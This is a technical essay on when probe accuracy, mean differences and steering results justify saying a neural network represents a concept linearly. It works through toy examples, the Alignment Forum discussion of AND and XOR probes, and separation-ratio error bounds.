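# Which distributional conditions justify saying that a neural network represents a concept linearly

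## What it means to say a network represents a concept linearly

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks encode concepts, such as whether a text is in French or whether a review is positive, as directions in the space of their internal activations. It grew out of work on word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words. In some models, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was roughly parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Many researchers who inspect or control language models now take the idea for granted. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

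Researchers usually get evidence about a particular concept in one of two ways. They train a linear classifier on the activations and find that it predicts the concept, or they add a fixed vector to the activations and find that the network's behaviour changes in the expected way. These results support different claims, although papers often report either one as support for the same hypothesis. How much each result supports depends on how the activations are distributed.

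### A network with two numbers

For a given input, a network computes a vector h of d numbers, called the activation, at each layer and position. In large language models, d is in the thousands, but most of the definitions make sense even with d = 2.

Take a toy network whose activation depends on two properties of a text: its language, with c = 1 for French and c = 0 for English, and its formality s, which takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often in each language:

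h = c·(2, 0) + s·(1, 1)

The English activations lie on a diagonal line from (−2, −2) to (2, 2). The French ones lie on a parallel line two units to the right, from (0, −2) to (4, 2). Each set of points, with its frequencies, is a class-conditional distribution, meaning the distribution of activations over the inputs where the concept is present, or over those where it is absent. These distributions depend on the choice of texts as well as on the network.

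The mean difference Δμ is the average French activation minus the average English one, which is (2, 0) here. It equals the vector that multiplies c only because formality is balanced across the two languages. If the French texts were one unit more formal on average, Δμ would be (3, 1). The within-class covariance matrix Σ describes how activations vary among inputs of the same class. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each coordinate, and its other entries measure how the coordinates vary together. Formality moves both coordinates equally, so every entry of Σ is 2 in both languages.

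A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by wᵀh + b, a weighted sum plus a constant. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples while the network stays fixed. In the toy network the weights w = (½, −½) cancel formality and return c exactly, so b = −½ puts the threshold halfway between the languages. The mean difference makes a poorer probe. Scoring along (2, 0) takes account of the first coordinate only, which runs from −2 to 2 in English and from 0 to 4 in French, and no threshold separates those ranges. (For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹Δμ corrects the mean difference for this kind of variation.)

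Steering means changing a network's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, most simply by adding a fixed vector. Adding (2, 0) to an English activation gives exactly the activation of a French text with the same formality. Raising the probe's score wᵀh by one along its weight vector w instead means adding w/‖w‖², which is (1, −1). This moves a neutral English text from (0, 0) to (1, −1), the activation of a somewhat informal French text. It moves the least formal English text to (−1, −3), which no input produces. So although the probe classifies the language perfectly, its weight vector is the wrong one to add for changing the language without changing the formality.

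### Four claims under one name

"The network represents French linearly" could mean any of four things about this network.

Saying that a network represents a concept linearly could mean that some linear function of the activation gives the concept. A strict version requires the function to return the concept's value, while a looser one requires only that a threshold on its output separate the two classes. Linear readout interests researchers partly because most layers begin with a linear map, so the next layer needs little computation to extract whatever a linear probe can. This justification depends on assumptions about what the reader of the information can compute. *Use and usability* (2026) points out, in a comparison of how several disciplines use the word "representation", that information is in a usable format only relative to such assumptions.

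The claim could instead be that changing the language while holding everything else fixed moves the activation by a constant vector v. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish this exact version from a looser one in which the direction is fixed but the length of the step may vary.

A linear probe can read out a concept perfectly even when changing the concept does not always shift the activation by the same vector. Suppose that switching to French moves the activation by (2, 0) in letters and by (0, −2) in transcripts of speech. Both shifts raise wᵀh by 1, so the probe remains perfect, but they are at right angles to each other. With equal numbers of letters and transcripts, the mean difference is (1, −1), which matches neither shift. A successful probe constrains the shift only along w.

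On a third reading, the whole activation is a sum of feature vectors with coefficients. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized this definition. Each feature i has a vector Wᵢ, and features active with strengths xᵢ produce the activation x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … The activation is linear in the features, which may be complicated nonlinear functions of the input. A later note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) acknowledged that the 2022 wording had conflated two ideas, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The note keeps only the second, under which features combine by addition and grow in intensity by scaling. This allows features that need several dimensions, such as circular ones.

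If the sum claim holds and the concept is one of the features, a constant shift follows, since raising the concept's coefficient from 0 to 1 adds that feature's vector. These conditions do not guarantee readout. For example, the toy network could have a third feature, whether the text is a question, with vector (0, 3). Every combination of language, formality and question would still land on its own point, so a suitable nonlinear function could recover the language without error, but no linear probe could. The neutral English statement at (0, 0) would lie directly between two very informal French texts, a statement at (0, −2) and a question at (0, 1), so no straight line could have both French points on one side and the English point on the other.

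Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study how many dimensions d a layer needs so that every feature can be recovered from its activations. They assume that an activation is a sum of features, with at most k of m possible features active at once. A classical result shows that d of order k·log(m/k) suffices with nonlinear decoding. For linear probes, they prove that d must be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and that order k²·log m is enough. The required dimension therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of active features when decoding must be linear. Their theorem treats features as given functions of the text and requires recovery on every sparse combination, which is stricter than requiring accuracy on a typical dataset.

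Finally, the phrase could mean that the network's later computation depends on the direction. A successful probe doesn't show this, because the later layers may ignore the information it finds. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, a 2026 paper on how language models acquire concepts, describes a test by Elazar and colleagues, who found a concept's direction with a linear probe, removed that direction from the activations and measured how much the model's performance fell. Steering is the other common test.

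### Why a probe is not a displacement

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that w and v are different kinds of things, even though a computer stores both as lists of d numbers. Yao, Li and Liu show this by asking what happens to each when the activations change coordinates.

Let h' = Ah for an invertible matrix A. A displacement v = h₂ − h₁ between two activations becomes v' = Ah₂ − Ah₁ = Av. A probe with weights w gives h the score wᵀh. To keep every score unchanged, the new weights must satisfy w'ᵀAh = wᵀh for all h, so w' = A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. The product wᵀv, which is how much the displacement raises the score, is the same in both coordinate systems.

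In the toy network, suppose A stretches the second coordinate by a factor of three. The displacement (2, 0) does not change, but the probe becomes (½, −⅙), so the angle between them falls from 45 degrees to about 18. Shrinking the second coordinate by a factor of ten would instead increase the angle to about 84 degrees. These changes need not affect what the network does. For word embeddings, Elhage and colleagues note that applying an invertible matrix to the embedding and undoing it in the weights that follow gives an identical model.

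Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts any probe into a displacement consistently across all coordinate systems is the one that always returns zero. Many changes of coordinates leave a given probe w unchanged because they move points only along directions that don't affect w's output. The rule would have to assign w a vector that all of these changes also leave unchanged, and only the zero vector meets that condition.

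An inner product, a rule ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb that assigns lengths and angles to vectors, makes the conversion possible. Given the matrix M, the probe w corresponds to the displacement M⁻¹w. In the ordinary Euclidean inner product, M is the identity, so the displacement has the same numbers as w. People who add probe weights to an activation assume this inner product, usually without saying so. In the toy network, an M that makes (2, 0) and (1, 1) perpendicular and of unit length would have worked better, because M⁻¹w is then (2, 0), the true displacement.

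| Claim | Object | After h' = Ah | Inner product needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | probe w, b | A⁻ᵀw, b | No |
| Constant shift | displacement v | Av | No |
| Sum of features | vectors Wᵢ, coefficients xᵢ | AWᵢ, same xᵢ | No |
| Use, tested by adding a measured displacement | v and its effect on the output | Av, same effect | No |
| Use, tested by adding probe weights | w treated as a displacement | Depends on M | Yes |

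The claims themselves mostly don't require an inner product, but the evidence for them often does. Computing Δμ takes only averages and subtraction, but an inner product is needed to calculate the cosine of the angle between two directions, measure the length of a steering vector, rank directions by how much variance they carry, or remove a direction by perpendicular projection. Where in the network the activation comes from also matters. In ordinary attention layers, queries and keys are vectors that determine how strongly each position draws on the others, and they affect the output only through their products with each other. Yao and colleagues point out that one can therefore transform the queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys, so the cosine between two keys could differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function.

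Current writing still treats a feature's vector and its probe as the same object. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines a linearly represented feature with a single vector φ that is both the direction corresponding to the feature's presence and the weights that detect it. In the toy network, no single vector can serve both purposes. Garg and colleagues construct networks that store and recover many features linearly even though each feature's probe is almost perpendicular to its feature vector. The construction needs long vectors, because if all probes and feature vectors have unit length, each probe must align with its feature vector as the recovery error goes to zero.

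The difference has practical effects. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compares several vectors for discouraging the language model Llama-3.1-70B from calling external tools on mathematics problems. The vectors were all scaled to the same length and added at layer 45. A linear probe separated the two classes of activation perfectly on validation data. Adding the probe's weight vector left average tool use at 1.235, whereas adding the difference between the two class means reduced it to 0.235.

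Results of this kind make failed interventions harder to interpret. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A linear probe predicted how much of the task remained with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. They then added to the activation the multiple of w that should have advanced the probe's reading by 0.2. Probes at later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not move towards those from further along in the task. They concluded that one can read progress from the activations but cannot steer with it. They may be right, but the vector they added was w/‖w‖² times the desired change, the same recipe that gave (1, −1) in the toy network. Real progress may move the activation in a different direction, so the failure of this vector does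 not show whether the model uses progress in its computation.

### Three versions that coincide at the last layer

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the best-known attempt to connect these claims. They distinguish three versions of the hypothesis:

- **Subspace:** the differences between pairs that vary only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen", all lie along one line.
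- **Measurement:** a linear probe gives the concept's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent.
- **Intervention:** adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Their proof starts from how a language model computes its output. The model turns a context x into a final activation λ(x), holds a vector γ(y) for each word y, and gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)). The normalizing constant cancels when the probability of "queen" is divided by that of "king", so the logarithm of the ratio is λ(x)ᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If all the female-minus-male differences between word vectors point the same way, as the subspace version requires, their shared direction therefore gives the weights of a linear probe on λ(x), as the measurement version requires.

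A steering vector must instead have a positive product with the target concept's word direction and a zero product with the word direction of every concept that can vary independently. In the toy network, the vector (2, 0) meets this condition because it raises the language score by one and leaves the formality score, which is the second coordinate, unchanged. Turning word directions into steering vectors requires an inner product, and Park and colleagues prove that training does not determine which one to use. They propose one under which independently variable concepts are perpendicular, and estimate it by the inverse covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. Under that inner product, the probe and the steering vector for a concept coincide. The proposal still leaves d numbers undetermined, which they set to one because they have no principle for choosing them.

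They tested this on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, word differences lined up with a common direction better than differences between random pairs did. When they added the male-to-female vector to the final activation for "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word. The perpendicularity they found between unrelated concepts is weaker evidence. According to Yao and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues later argued that random directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that rescaling by an inverse covariance can produce the same effect.

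This theory concerns the final layer. The cancellation works because the network computes the word probabilities from λ(x) using only one linear map and a normalisation, whereas an activation from the middle of the network must still pass through many nonlinear layers. Park and colleagues say that they do not address intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues find that probing and steering tend to work best in the middle of the network, so the theorems and most of the experiments are about different activations.

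Lee and colleagues suggest that the three versions can be unified at any layer, because adding αv to an activation h raises the score vᵀh by α‖v‖². The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the probe is v itself, and equating the two requires an inner product. It also describes only the change in the score, not what the later layers do.

### What a testable claim has to specify

In their survey, Lee and colleagues mainly argue that the question "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" has no answer as it stands. The strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, already has counterexamples. The weak form, that they represent some features as directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a feature that fails the test was not one of those features. The survey therefore proposes that a claim becomes testable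 only when its author specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

Experiments support the last two items in particular. Nanda and colleagues fitted linear probes to a network trained on records of Othello games. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Probes on the same network and squares reached 99 per cent when the feature was defined instead as whether the stone belonged to the player or the opponent.

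Whether a concept appears linear can depend on the dataset. Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 image models to see whether changing the number shown from two to three moves the activation in the same direction in pictures of dots, fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. Within one type of image, these steps shared a direction more than chance would predict in every combination of model and image type. Across types, this held in only 46.9 per cent of combinations. A researcher who found a linear concept in pictures of fingers would therefore often fail to find it after adding the other three types. Even within one type, the shift was not constant. In one supervised model, the average cosine between a single step and the typical step was between 0.45 and 0.59, where 1 would mean parallel. The steps are also approximate, because no photograph of two fingers has an exact counterpart with three,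 so the experimenters had to pair images whose activations were close together.

With the four items fixed, Lee and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims. A network has formed a linear representation of a feature if some linear function predicts the feature on the dataset with an average error below a stated tolerance. It uses that representation if a specified intervention on the activation produces the matching change in output. Much of the literature does not distinguish readout from use in this way. The definitions do not treat the constant shift separately, and they leave the choice of intervention, on which the tool-use result depended, to the experimenter.

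This definition uses the dataset only to compute averages. But two datasets run through the same layer of the same model can produce class-conditional distributions with very different shapes. The classes may be far apart or overlap, each may form one cluster or several, and one may vary in directions where the other does not. A probe's average error reduces all of this to a single number, and the mean difference depends only on the two class means. Naming the dataset makes a claim testable, but it doesn't settle which properties of the activation distribution justify which claim.

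## The counterexample that raised the question

A discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety work, shows how easily an argument about probes can depend on an unnoticed assumption about the distribution. In January 2024, Sam Marks's post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* called a binary feature linearly represented if some linear probe classifies it accurately. Marks noted that he would normally reserve the term for something stronger, which would at least require the model to use the direction. The post was about XOR, which is true when exactly one of two features is true. Probes had read XORs from a language model's activations where Marks saw no reason for the model to compute them. This surprised him because, he wrote, a model that linearly represents a and b automatically represents a AND b and a OR b, whereas XOR takes extra work.

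A reader replied with a distribution in which probes classify a and b each perfectly, but no probe classifies a AND b perfectly. Marks agreed that his definition failed in this case and tried to identify which assumption would rule out such cases.

### Why AND comes free with four points

Marks's argument works if every input lands on one of four points. Suppose the activation is (a, b), where each feature is 1 when true and 0 when false, so the four points are the corners of a square. The score a + b is 2 when both features are true, 1 when one is, and 0 when neither is. A threshold of 3/2 on this score gives a AND b, and a threshold of 1/2 gives a OR b. The argument also works if the activation is aμa + bμb, for any two vectors μa and μb that are not parallel. The four points then form a parallelogram, which a linear change of coordinates turns back into the square, and the same change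 of coordinates converts the probe.

No threshold on any linear score gives XOR. Suppose that w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c were positive at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and negative at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Adding the two positive values gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, but adding the two negative values gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0, which is a contradiction. A linear probe must therefore get at least one corner wrong, so its accuracy is at most 75 per cent when the four combinations are equally common. The OR probe reaches 75 per cent because it is wrong only at (1, 1). XOR and its complement are the only two of the 16 Boolean functions of two variables that a line cannot separate, as the lecture notes *The XOR Problem* point out.

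Linear probes can read both a OR b and a AND b, but subtracting one score from the other does not give XOR, even though XOR is "a OR b, but not a AND b". The two probes have the same weights, (1, 1), and differ only in their constants, so the subtraction cancels the weights and leaves a constant. Building XOR from them requires applying a threshold or another nonlinear function before combining the results. The shared weights also mean that a AND b has no direction of its own here, since moving along (1, 1) raises the score for OR just as much.

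### The uniform square

The reader's example keeps the two coordinates but spreads the data over the whole square instead of only its corners. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and uniform on [0, 1], let a be true when x₁ is above 0.5, and let b be true when x₂ is above 0.5. The probes x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ − 0.5 classify a and b without error. The feature a AND b is true in the upper right quarter of the square, and no straight line separates that quarter from the rest.

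To find the best line, start with those of the form x₁ + x₂ = t, for t between 1 and 3/2, and answer yes above the line. This misses a triangle of true cases at the inner corner (½, ½), with two sides of length t − 1 and an area of (t − 1)²/2. It also wrongly accepts two triangles of false cases, one beside (1, ½) and one beside (½, 1), each with two sides of length 3/2 − t. Together these have an area of (3/2 − t)². The error rate is therefore

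E(t) = (t − 1)²/2 + (3/2 − t)²

Its derivative is 3t − 4, so the minimum is at t = 4/3, where E = 1/18 + 1/36 = 1/12.

Tilting the line doesn't help. At the optimum, sliding the line slightly must gain as much correctly classified area as it loses, so half of the line's length inside the square must lie in the true quarter. The gains and losses from pivoting it slightly must also balance, so that half must be in the middle of the segment. Only the line x₁ + x₂ = 4/3 satisfies both conditions. It runs from (1, ⅓) to (⅓, 1) and enters the true quarter a quarter of the way along. The best probe for a AND b is therefore right on 11/12 of the square, or about 92 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for always answering no.

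### Whether 92 per cent is accurate

Marks's definition requires an accurate probe but sets no accuracy threshold. The square is a counterexample to his claim if the probe must be perfect, but an example of it if 90 per cent accuracy is enough.

The probe does worse on the cases that matter than its overall accuracy suggests. It misses two ninths of the true cases (1/18 of the square), while raising a false alarm on only 1/27 of the others. Its accuracy also depends on the mix of inputs. If an experimenter resamples the data so that half the cases are true, the best line moves to x₁ + x₂ = 6/5 and its accuracy falls to 90 per cent. But guessing then scores only 50 per cent, so the same geometry would probably look more impressive in a paper.

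A different distribution can push the accuracy of the best linear probe for a AND b well below 92 per cent. If a quarter of the inputs lie at each of (0, 0), (1, 0.49), (0.49, 1) and (0.51, 0.51), thresholds at 0.5 still classify a and b perfectly, and all four combinations are equally common. But the only point where both are true lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so no linear probe for a AND b can do better than 75 per cent, which is what always answering no achieves. A linear probe can classify XOR perfectly, because x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.25 exactly when one feature is true and the other is false. Perfect probes for a and b therefore don't guarantee that a linear probe for a AND b can beat always answering no, and Marks's contrast between AND and XOR can reverse.

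The problem in this last example is that turning b on moves the activation by (0.49, 1) when a is false and by (−0.49, 0.02) when a is true. Marks had assumed that this shift is constant. Spread cannot be the problem, because the points in this example have no spread.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use essentially the same square to show that two separable features can have an AND that is not separable, even when their probes are perpendicular. They therefore adopt a stricter definition, in which a feature is ε-linearly represented if some linear score is within ε of the feature's value (0 or 1) on every input. Garg and colleagues use the same kind of standard. It requires the spread of each class along the probe to be small compared with the gap between the classes.

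The uniform square is not a counterexample under this definition, because a does not meet it. a jumps from 0 to 1 at x₁ = 0.5, while a linear score changes gradually, so the error must approach or exceed ½ on one side of the jump. When a and b both meet the definition with a small enough ε, their AND is linearly separable. The sum of their scores is above 2 − 2ε if both are true and below 1 + 2ε otherwise, so a threshold of 3/2 works whenever ε is at most ¼. For the AND of k features, the same argument requires ε to be at most 1/(2k).

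Even then, "automatically" is too strong. The conclusion is only that a AND b is separable, which is weaker than the assumption about a and b. With four exact points, linear scores match a and b without error, but the best linear score for a AND b is (x₁ + x₂)/2 − ¼, which is off by ¼ at every corner. No linear score has a smaller maximum error. The values of a linear score at opposite corners of a square have the same sum for both pairs, whereas for AND the sums are 1 and 0, so the absolute errors at the four corners must total at least 1.

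The network can still compute a AND b. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them are enough on the square, because ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which is above 0.5 exactly when both features are true. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons so that a linear readout could recover the AND of any pair among 100 binary inputs, with three inputs active at a time. The neurons that respond to a given pair fall into four groups. In a simplified version of the circuit, the vector of readout weights on those groups has length 6.8 for a single input, 8 for AND and 16.3 for XOR. Larger weights amplify noise, so AND is nearly as easy to read as a single input, and XOR is noticeably harder.

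### The conditions Marks proposed

Marks called the uniform square a bit pathological because a uniform distribution has no peak at its mean, and because he believed that the square varied most along x₁ + x₂, the direction that a probe for AND needs. He suggested two conditions to exclude such cases, though he wasn't sure they were the right ones. Each class-conditional distribution should be unimodal, with its mode at its mean, and its variance along any direction should not be too large relative to the difference between the class means, though he gave no threshold.

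Another reader corrected the claim about variance. The two coordinates are independent and each has variance 1/12, so the variance along any unit vector (cos θ, sin θ) is (cos²θ + sin²θ)/12 = 1/12. The diagonal is longer than the sides of the square, but more points project near its middle than near its ends, which exactly offsets the extra length. Marks had pictured the projection as uniform over the diagonal's length of √2, which would give a variance of 1/6.

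The same reader thought that unimodality was irrelevant, and if anything pointed the wrong way. Marks answered by describing the kind of distribution he had in mind. It has four clusters, one for each combination of a and b:

| a | b | Distribution of the activation |
|---|---|---|
| false | false | N(0, Σ) |
| true | false | N(μa, Σ) |
| false | true | N(μb, Σ) |
| true | true | N(μa + μb, Σ) |

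Here N(m, Σ) is a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance Σ. Marks expected real activations to be only roughly Gaussian, with roughly equal covariances. He expected probability to fall away from the centre of each cluster, and the clusters to be narrow compared with the distances between them. The reader withdrew the stronger objection but still doubted that unimodality was exactly the right condition.

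That doubt seems justified, because the model violates the condition as Marks first stated it. The inputs where a is true form two clusters, centred on μa and μa + μb. If b is true half the time, the mean of this class lies midway between them. Two equal Gaussian clusters merge into a single peak only if their centres are at most two standard deviations apart. At four standard deviations, the density at the class mean is about 27 per cent of the density at either peak. So the condition has to apply to each combination of features rather than to each class of a single feature. This makes it harder to check, because an experimenter with labels only for a cannot group the inputs by combination, and m binary features have 2ᵐ combinations.

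### Error rates with four clusters

The model replaces the argument about what counts as pathological with a calculation. Suppose μa and μb are perpendicular with the same length δ, the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, and the four combinations are equally common.

The best boundary for a is perpendicular to μa and crosses it at its midpoint. Each cluster centre is δ/2 from the boundary, so the error rate is Φ(−δ/(2σ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

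For a AND b, the probe scores activations along μa + μb. The cluster centres in that direction lie at 0, δ/√2 (twice) and √2·δ. The boundary must separate the last centre from the middle two, and if it is halfway between them, it is δ/(2√2) from all three. The cluster at 0 is three times as far away and adds almost no errors, so the error rate is about ¾·Φ(−δ/(2√2σ)).

The same reasoning applies to the AND of k features with perpendicular vectors. The nearest false clusters are missing exactly one feature, and the boundary is δ/(2√k) from them and from the true cluster.

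| Concept | Distance to boundary | Errors, δ = 4σ | True cases missed, δ = 4σ | Errors, δ = 8σ | True cases missed, δ = 8σ | Errors if always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | δ/2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.003% | 0.003% | 50% |
| a AND b | δ/(2√2) | 5.9% | 7.9% | 0.18% | 0.23% | 25% |
| AND of four features | δ/4 | 5.0% | 15.9% | 0.71% | 2.3% | 6.25% |

With well-separated clusters, then, Marks's claim is close to true for two features. At δ = 8σ a probe for a AND b is wrong less than once in 500 inputs. It is still wrong about 55 times as often as the probe for a, so AND inherits separability from its parts but not their error rates. (The halfway boundary is also not quite the best one for AND, because two false clusters lie near it and only one true cluster. Moving it slightly towards the true cluster lowers the error at δ = 4σ from 5.9 to 5.5 per cent.)

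The claim weakens as the number of features grows. At δ = 4σ, the probe for the AND of four features misses 16 per cent of the true cases and barely beats always answering no. Its error rate is lower than that for a AND b only because the AND of four features is true for one input in 16. With nine features, the halfway boundary gives an error rate of 0.66 per cent, more than three times that of always answering no. The AND of k features needs clusters √k times as far apart to keep them as many σ from the boundary as they are for a single feature.

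The uniform square fits the same scheme. Its four quarters are flat clusters whose centres are ½ apart, with a standard deviation of about 0.144 along each axis, so δ is about 3.5σ. Gaussian clusters with that spacing would have an error rate of 7.6 per cent for a AND b with the best threshold, compared with 8.3 per cent for the square. Replacing the flat clusters with Gaussian ones therefore makes little difference to AND, but it raises the error rate for a from zero to 4.2 per cent. The square's clusters are unusual in having sharp edges, which allow perfect probes for a and b at a spacing where Gaussian clusters would overlap. A researcher who saw only the perfect scores would overestimate how well separated the clusters were.

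High probe accuracy on a also doesn't show how much of the activation's variance a accounts for. In 4,096 dimensions, with noise σ along each and δ = 4σ, a contributes about 0.1 per cent of the total variance, although its probe is right 97.7 per cent of the time. A high probe score is therefore compatible with both kinds of network that *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) distinguishes: one whose activations vary mainly with the variable, and one that represents the variable linearly as a small part of many other things.

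The figures for AND also depend on the angle between μa and μb. If that angle is θ, the distance to the boundary is δ·cos(θ/2)/2 for "a AND b" and δ·sin(θ/2)/2 for "a but not b". At 120 degrees these distances are 0.25δ and 0.43δ, and at 60 degrees the values are swapped. The two are equally easy to separate when the vectors are perpendicular.

Some evidence suggests that real activations resemble this arrangement. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what must be true of an image model for linear probes trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all of them, with every suitable training set yielding the same predicted probabilities. For binary concepts and probes trained by gradient descent on the usual classification loss, they proved that the activation must be a sum of one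 vector per concept, and that the shifts for different concepts must be perpendicular. They found this structure in part in the image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, with shifts close to perpendicular, and models with more of this structure did better on unseen combinations. The theorem assumes a single activation for each combination of concepts, so it constrains the centres of the clusters but not how widely the activations spread around them.

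## How far apart the classes are relative to their spread

The weakest condition one could place on the two classes is that their means differ (Δμ ≠ 0). *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that if the means are equal, no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant prediction, for any loss that is convex in the predictor's score. It also proves that if the means differ, some linear predictor beats the best constant under log loss, the usual choice for training probes.

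If both classes have the same mean, no linear predictor can beat the best constant predictor under a convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, a class's average loss is at least the loss at its average score, which is wᵀμ + b for a class with mean μ. Equal means give both classes the same average score, so a constant predictor that returns this score does at least as well. If the means differ, a linear predictor can beat the best constant predictor under log loss. The best constant score is the log-odds of the concept's overall frequency p. Adding small weights w changes the average loss by about −p(1 − p)·wᵀΔμ, where Δμ is the difference between the class means, so small weights along Δμ reduce the loss.

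Belrose and colleagues used the theorem to erase concepts from activations while changing the activations as little as possible. For a binary concept, their method applies a linear probe to each activation, then subtracts a multiple of the mean difference Δμ set by the probe's output. In the toy network with two languages, it subtracts (c − ½)·(2, 0), which puts the English and French activations on the same line.

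The theorem is about loss, and accuracy can behave differently. Suppose the activation is a single number that is always 0 when the concept is absent. When the concept is present, it is 1 for nine inputs in ten and −9 for the tenth. Both means are 0, so a probe trained on log loss learns to return a constant. Yet a threshold at ½ classifies every absent case and 90 per cent of the present ones correctly. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, make the same point about AUROC, the probability that a random input with the concept scores higher than a random input without it. (Equal means also leave room for differences in variance, which nonlinear classifiers can use.)

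### Why a difference in means says so little

Activations meet this condition for almost any concept a researcher might test, because a concept gets a mean difference from its correlations with other concepts. Suppose that 55 per cent of the texts written before noon are French, compared with 45 per cent of those written later, and that the toy network's activations contain no other information about the time of writing. The mean difference for "written before noon" is then (0.55 − 0.45)·(2, 0) = (0.2, 0). If half the texts were written before noon, a linear probe can lower the log loss from 0.693 to 0.688 and reach 55 per cent accuracy, but few people would conclude from this that the network represents the time of day.

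By the same arithmetic, a mean difference that is zero over one dataset need not be zero within its subsets or on other samples. He et al. consider a concept z that is statistically associated with another concept, the task. They prove that if the mean activations for the classes of z are equal both over the whole dataset and within each value of the task, the activations must have lost all linear information about the task. So if the task stays linearly readable, removing the overall mean difference for z leaves a difference within at least one value of the task. In their chest X-ray experiments, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and z was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE had equalized the overall means, classifiers could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. The overall means are also equal only on the sample used to fit LEACE. On any other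 finite sample they will differ slightly, even if the labels were random.

A nonzero Δμ is therefore poor evidence that a network represents a concept linearly. To support that claim, the distance between the class means has to be large relative to the spread of the classes.

### The gap in units of spread

The natural unit is the spread of the scores that a probe produces. For weights w, the mean scores of the two classes differ by wᵀΔμ. A class with covariance Σ has scores with standard deviation √(wᵀΣw), so let σ₁(w) and σ₀(w) be these values for the classes with and without the concept. The separation ratio along w is

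κ(w) = |wᵀΔμ| / (σ₁(w) + σ₀(w))

Doubling w doubles both the numerator and the denominator of κ, so κ depends only on the direction of w. Invertible changes of coordinates also leave κ unchanged if the probe changes along with the activations, because every score stays the same. So κ, unlike angles and lengths, doesn't depend on the choice of inner product.

Psychologists and engineers more often use the discriminability index d′, which divides the same gap by the root mean square of the two standard deviations:

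d′(w) = |wᵀΔμ| / √((σ₁(w)² + σ₀(w)²)/2)

If the two standard deviations are equal, d′ is 2κ; otherwise it is between 1.41κ and 2κ. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) applies this formula to a language model's activations after projecting them onto a line, such as the mean difference or the weights of a trained probe. Two papers that choose different lines can report very different values of d′ for the same activations. In the toy network, κ is 2/(2√2), or about 0.71, along the mean difference, but it is infinite along the probe (½, −½) because the scores there have no spread within either class.

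To describe the classes themselves, one can take the largest value over all directions. When both classes have the same invertible covariance Σ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(wᵀΔμ)² ≤ (wᵀΣw)·(ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ)

with equality when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, the discriminant direction. The largest d′ is therefore √(ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ), known as the Mahalanobis distance between the classes, and the largest κ is half of it. With unequal covariances there is no such formula. The best direction is then the one that minimizes σ₁(w) + σ₀(w) among all w with wᵀΔμ = 1. This is a convex problem, so standard software can find the global optimum.

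### What κ guarantees for any distribution

A value of κ limits a probe's error rate even if nothing else is known about the shapes of the two classes. The proof uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how often a random variable X with mean m and standard deviation σ can exceed its mean by t or more. For any u ≥ 0, whenever X − m ≥ t, the square (X − m + u)² is at least (t + u)². The average of that square is σ² + u², so

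P(X − m ≥ t) ≤ (σ² + u²)/(t + u)²

The right-hand side is smallest at u = σ²/t, where it equals σ²/(σ² + t²). If t is κ standard deviations, this is 1/(1 + κ²).

We choose the probe's sign so that the class with the concept has the higher mean score, and set the threshold κσ₀ above the mean of the class without it. The means are κ(σ₀ + σ₁) apart, so the threshold is also κσ₁ below the higher mean. A misclassified example must therefore score at least κ standard deviations from its class mean, in the direction of the other class's mean. This limits the error rate in each class to at most 1/(1 + κ²), regardless of the class proportions in the data.

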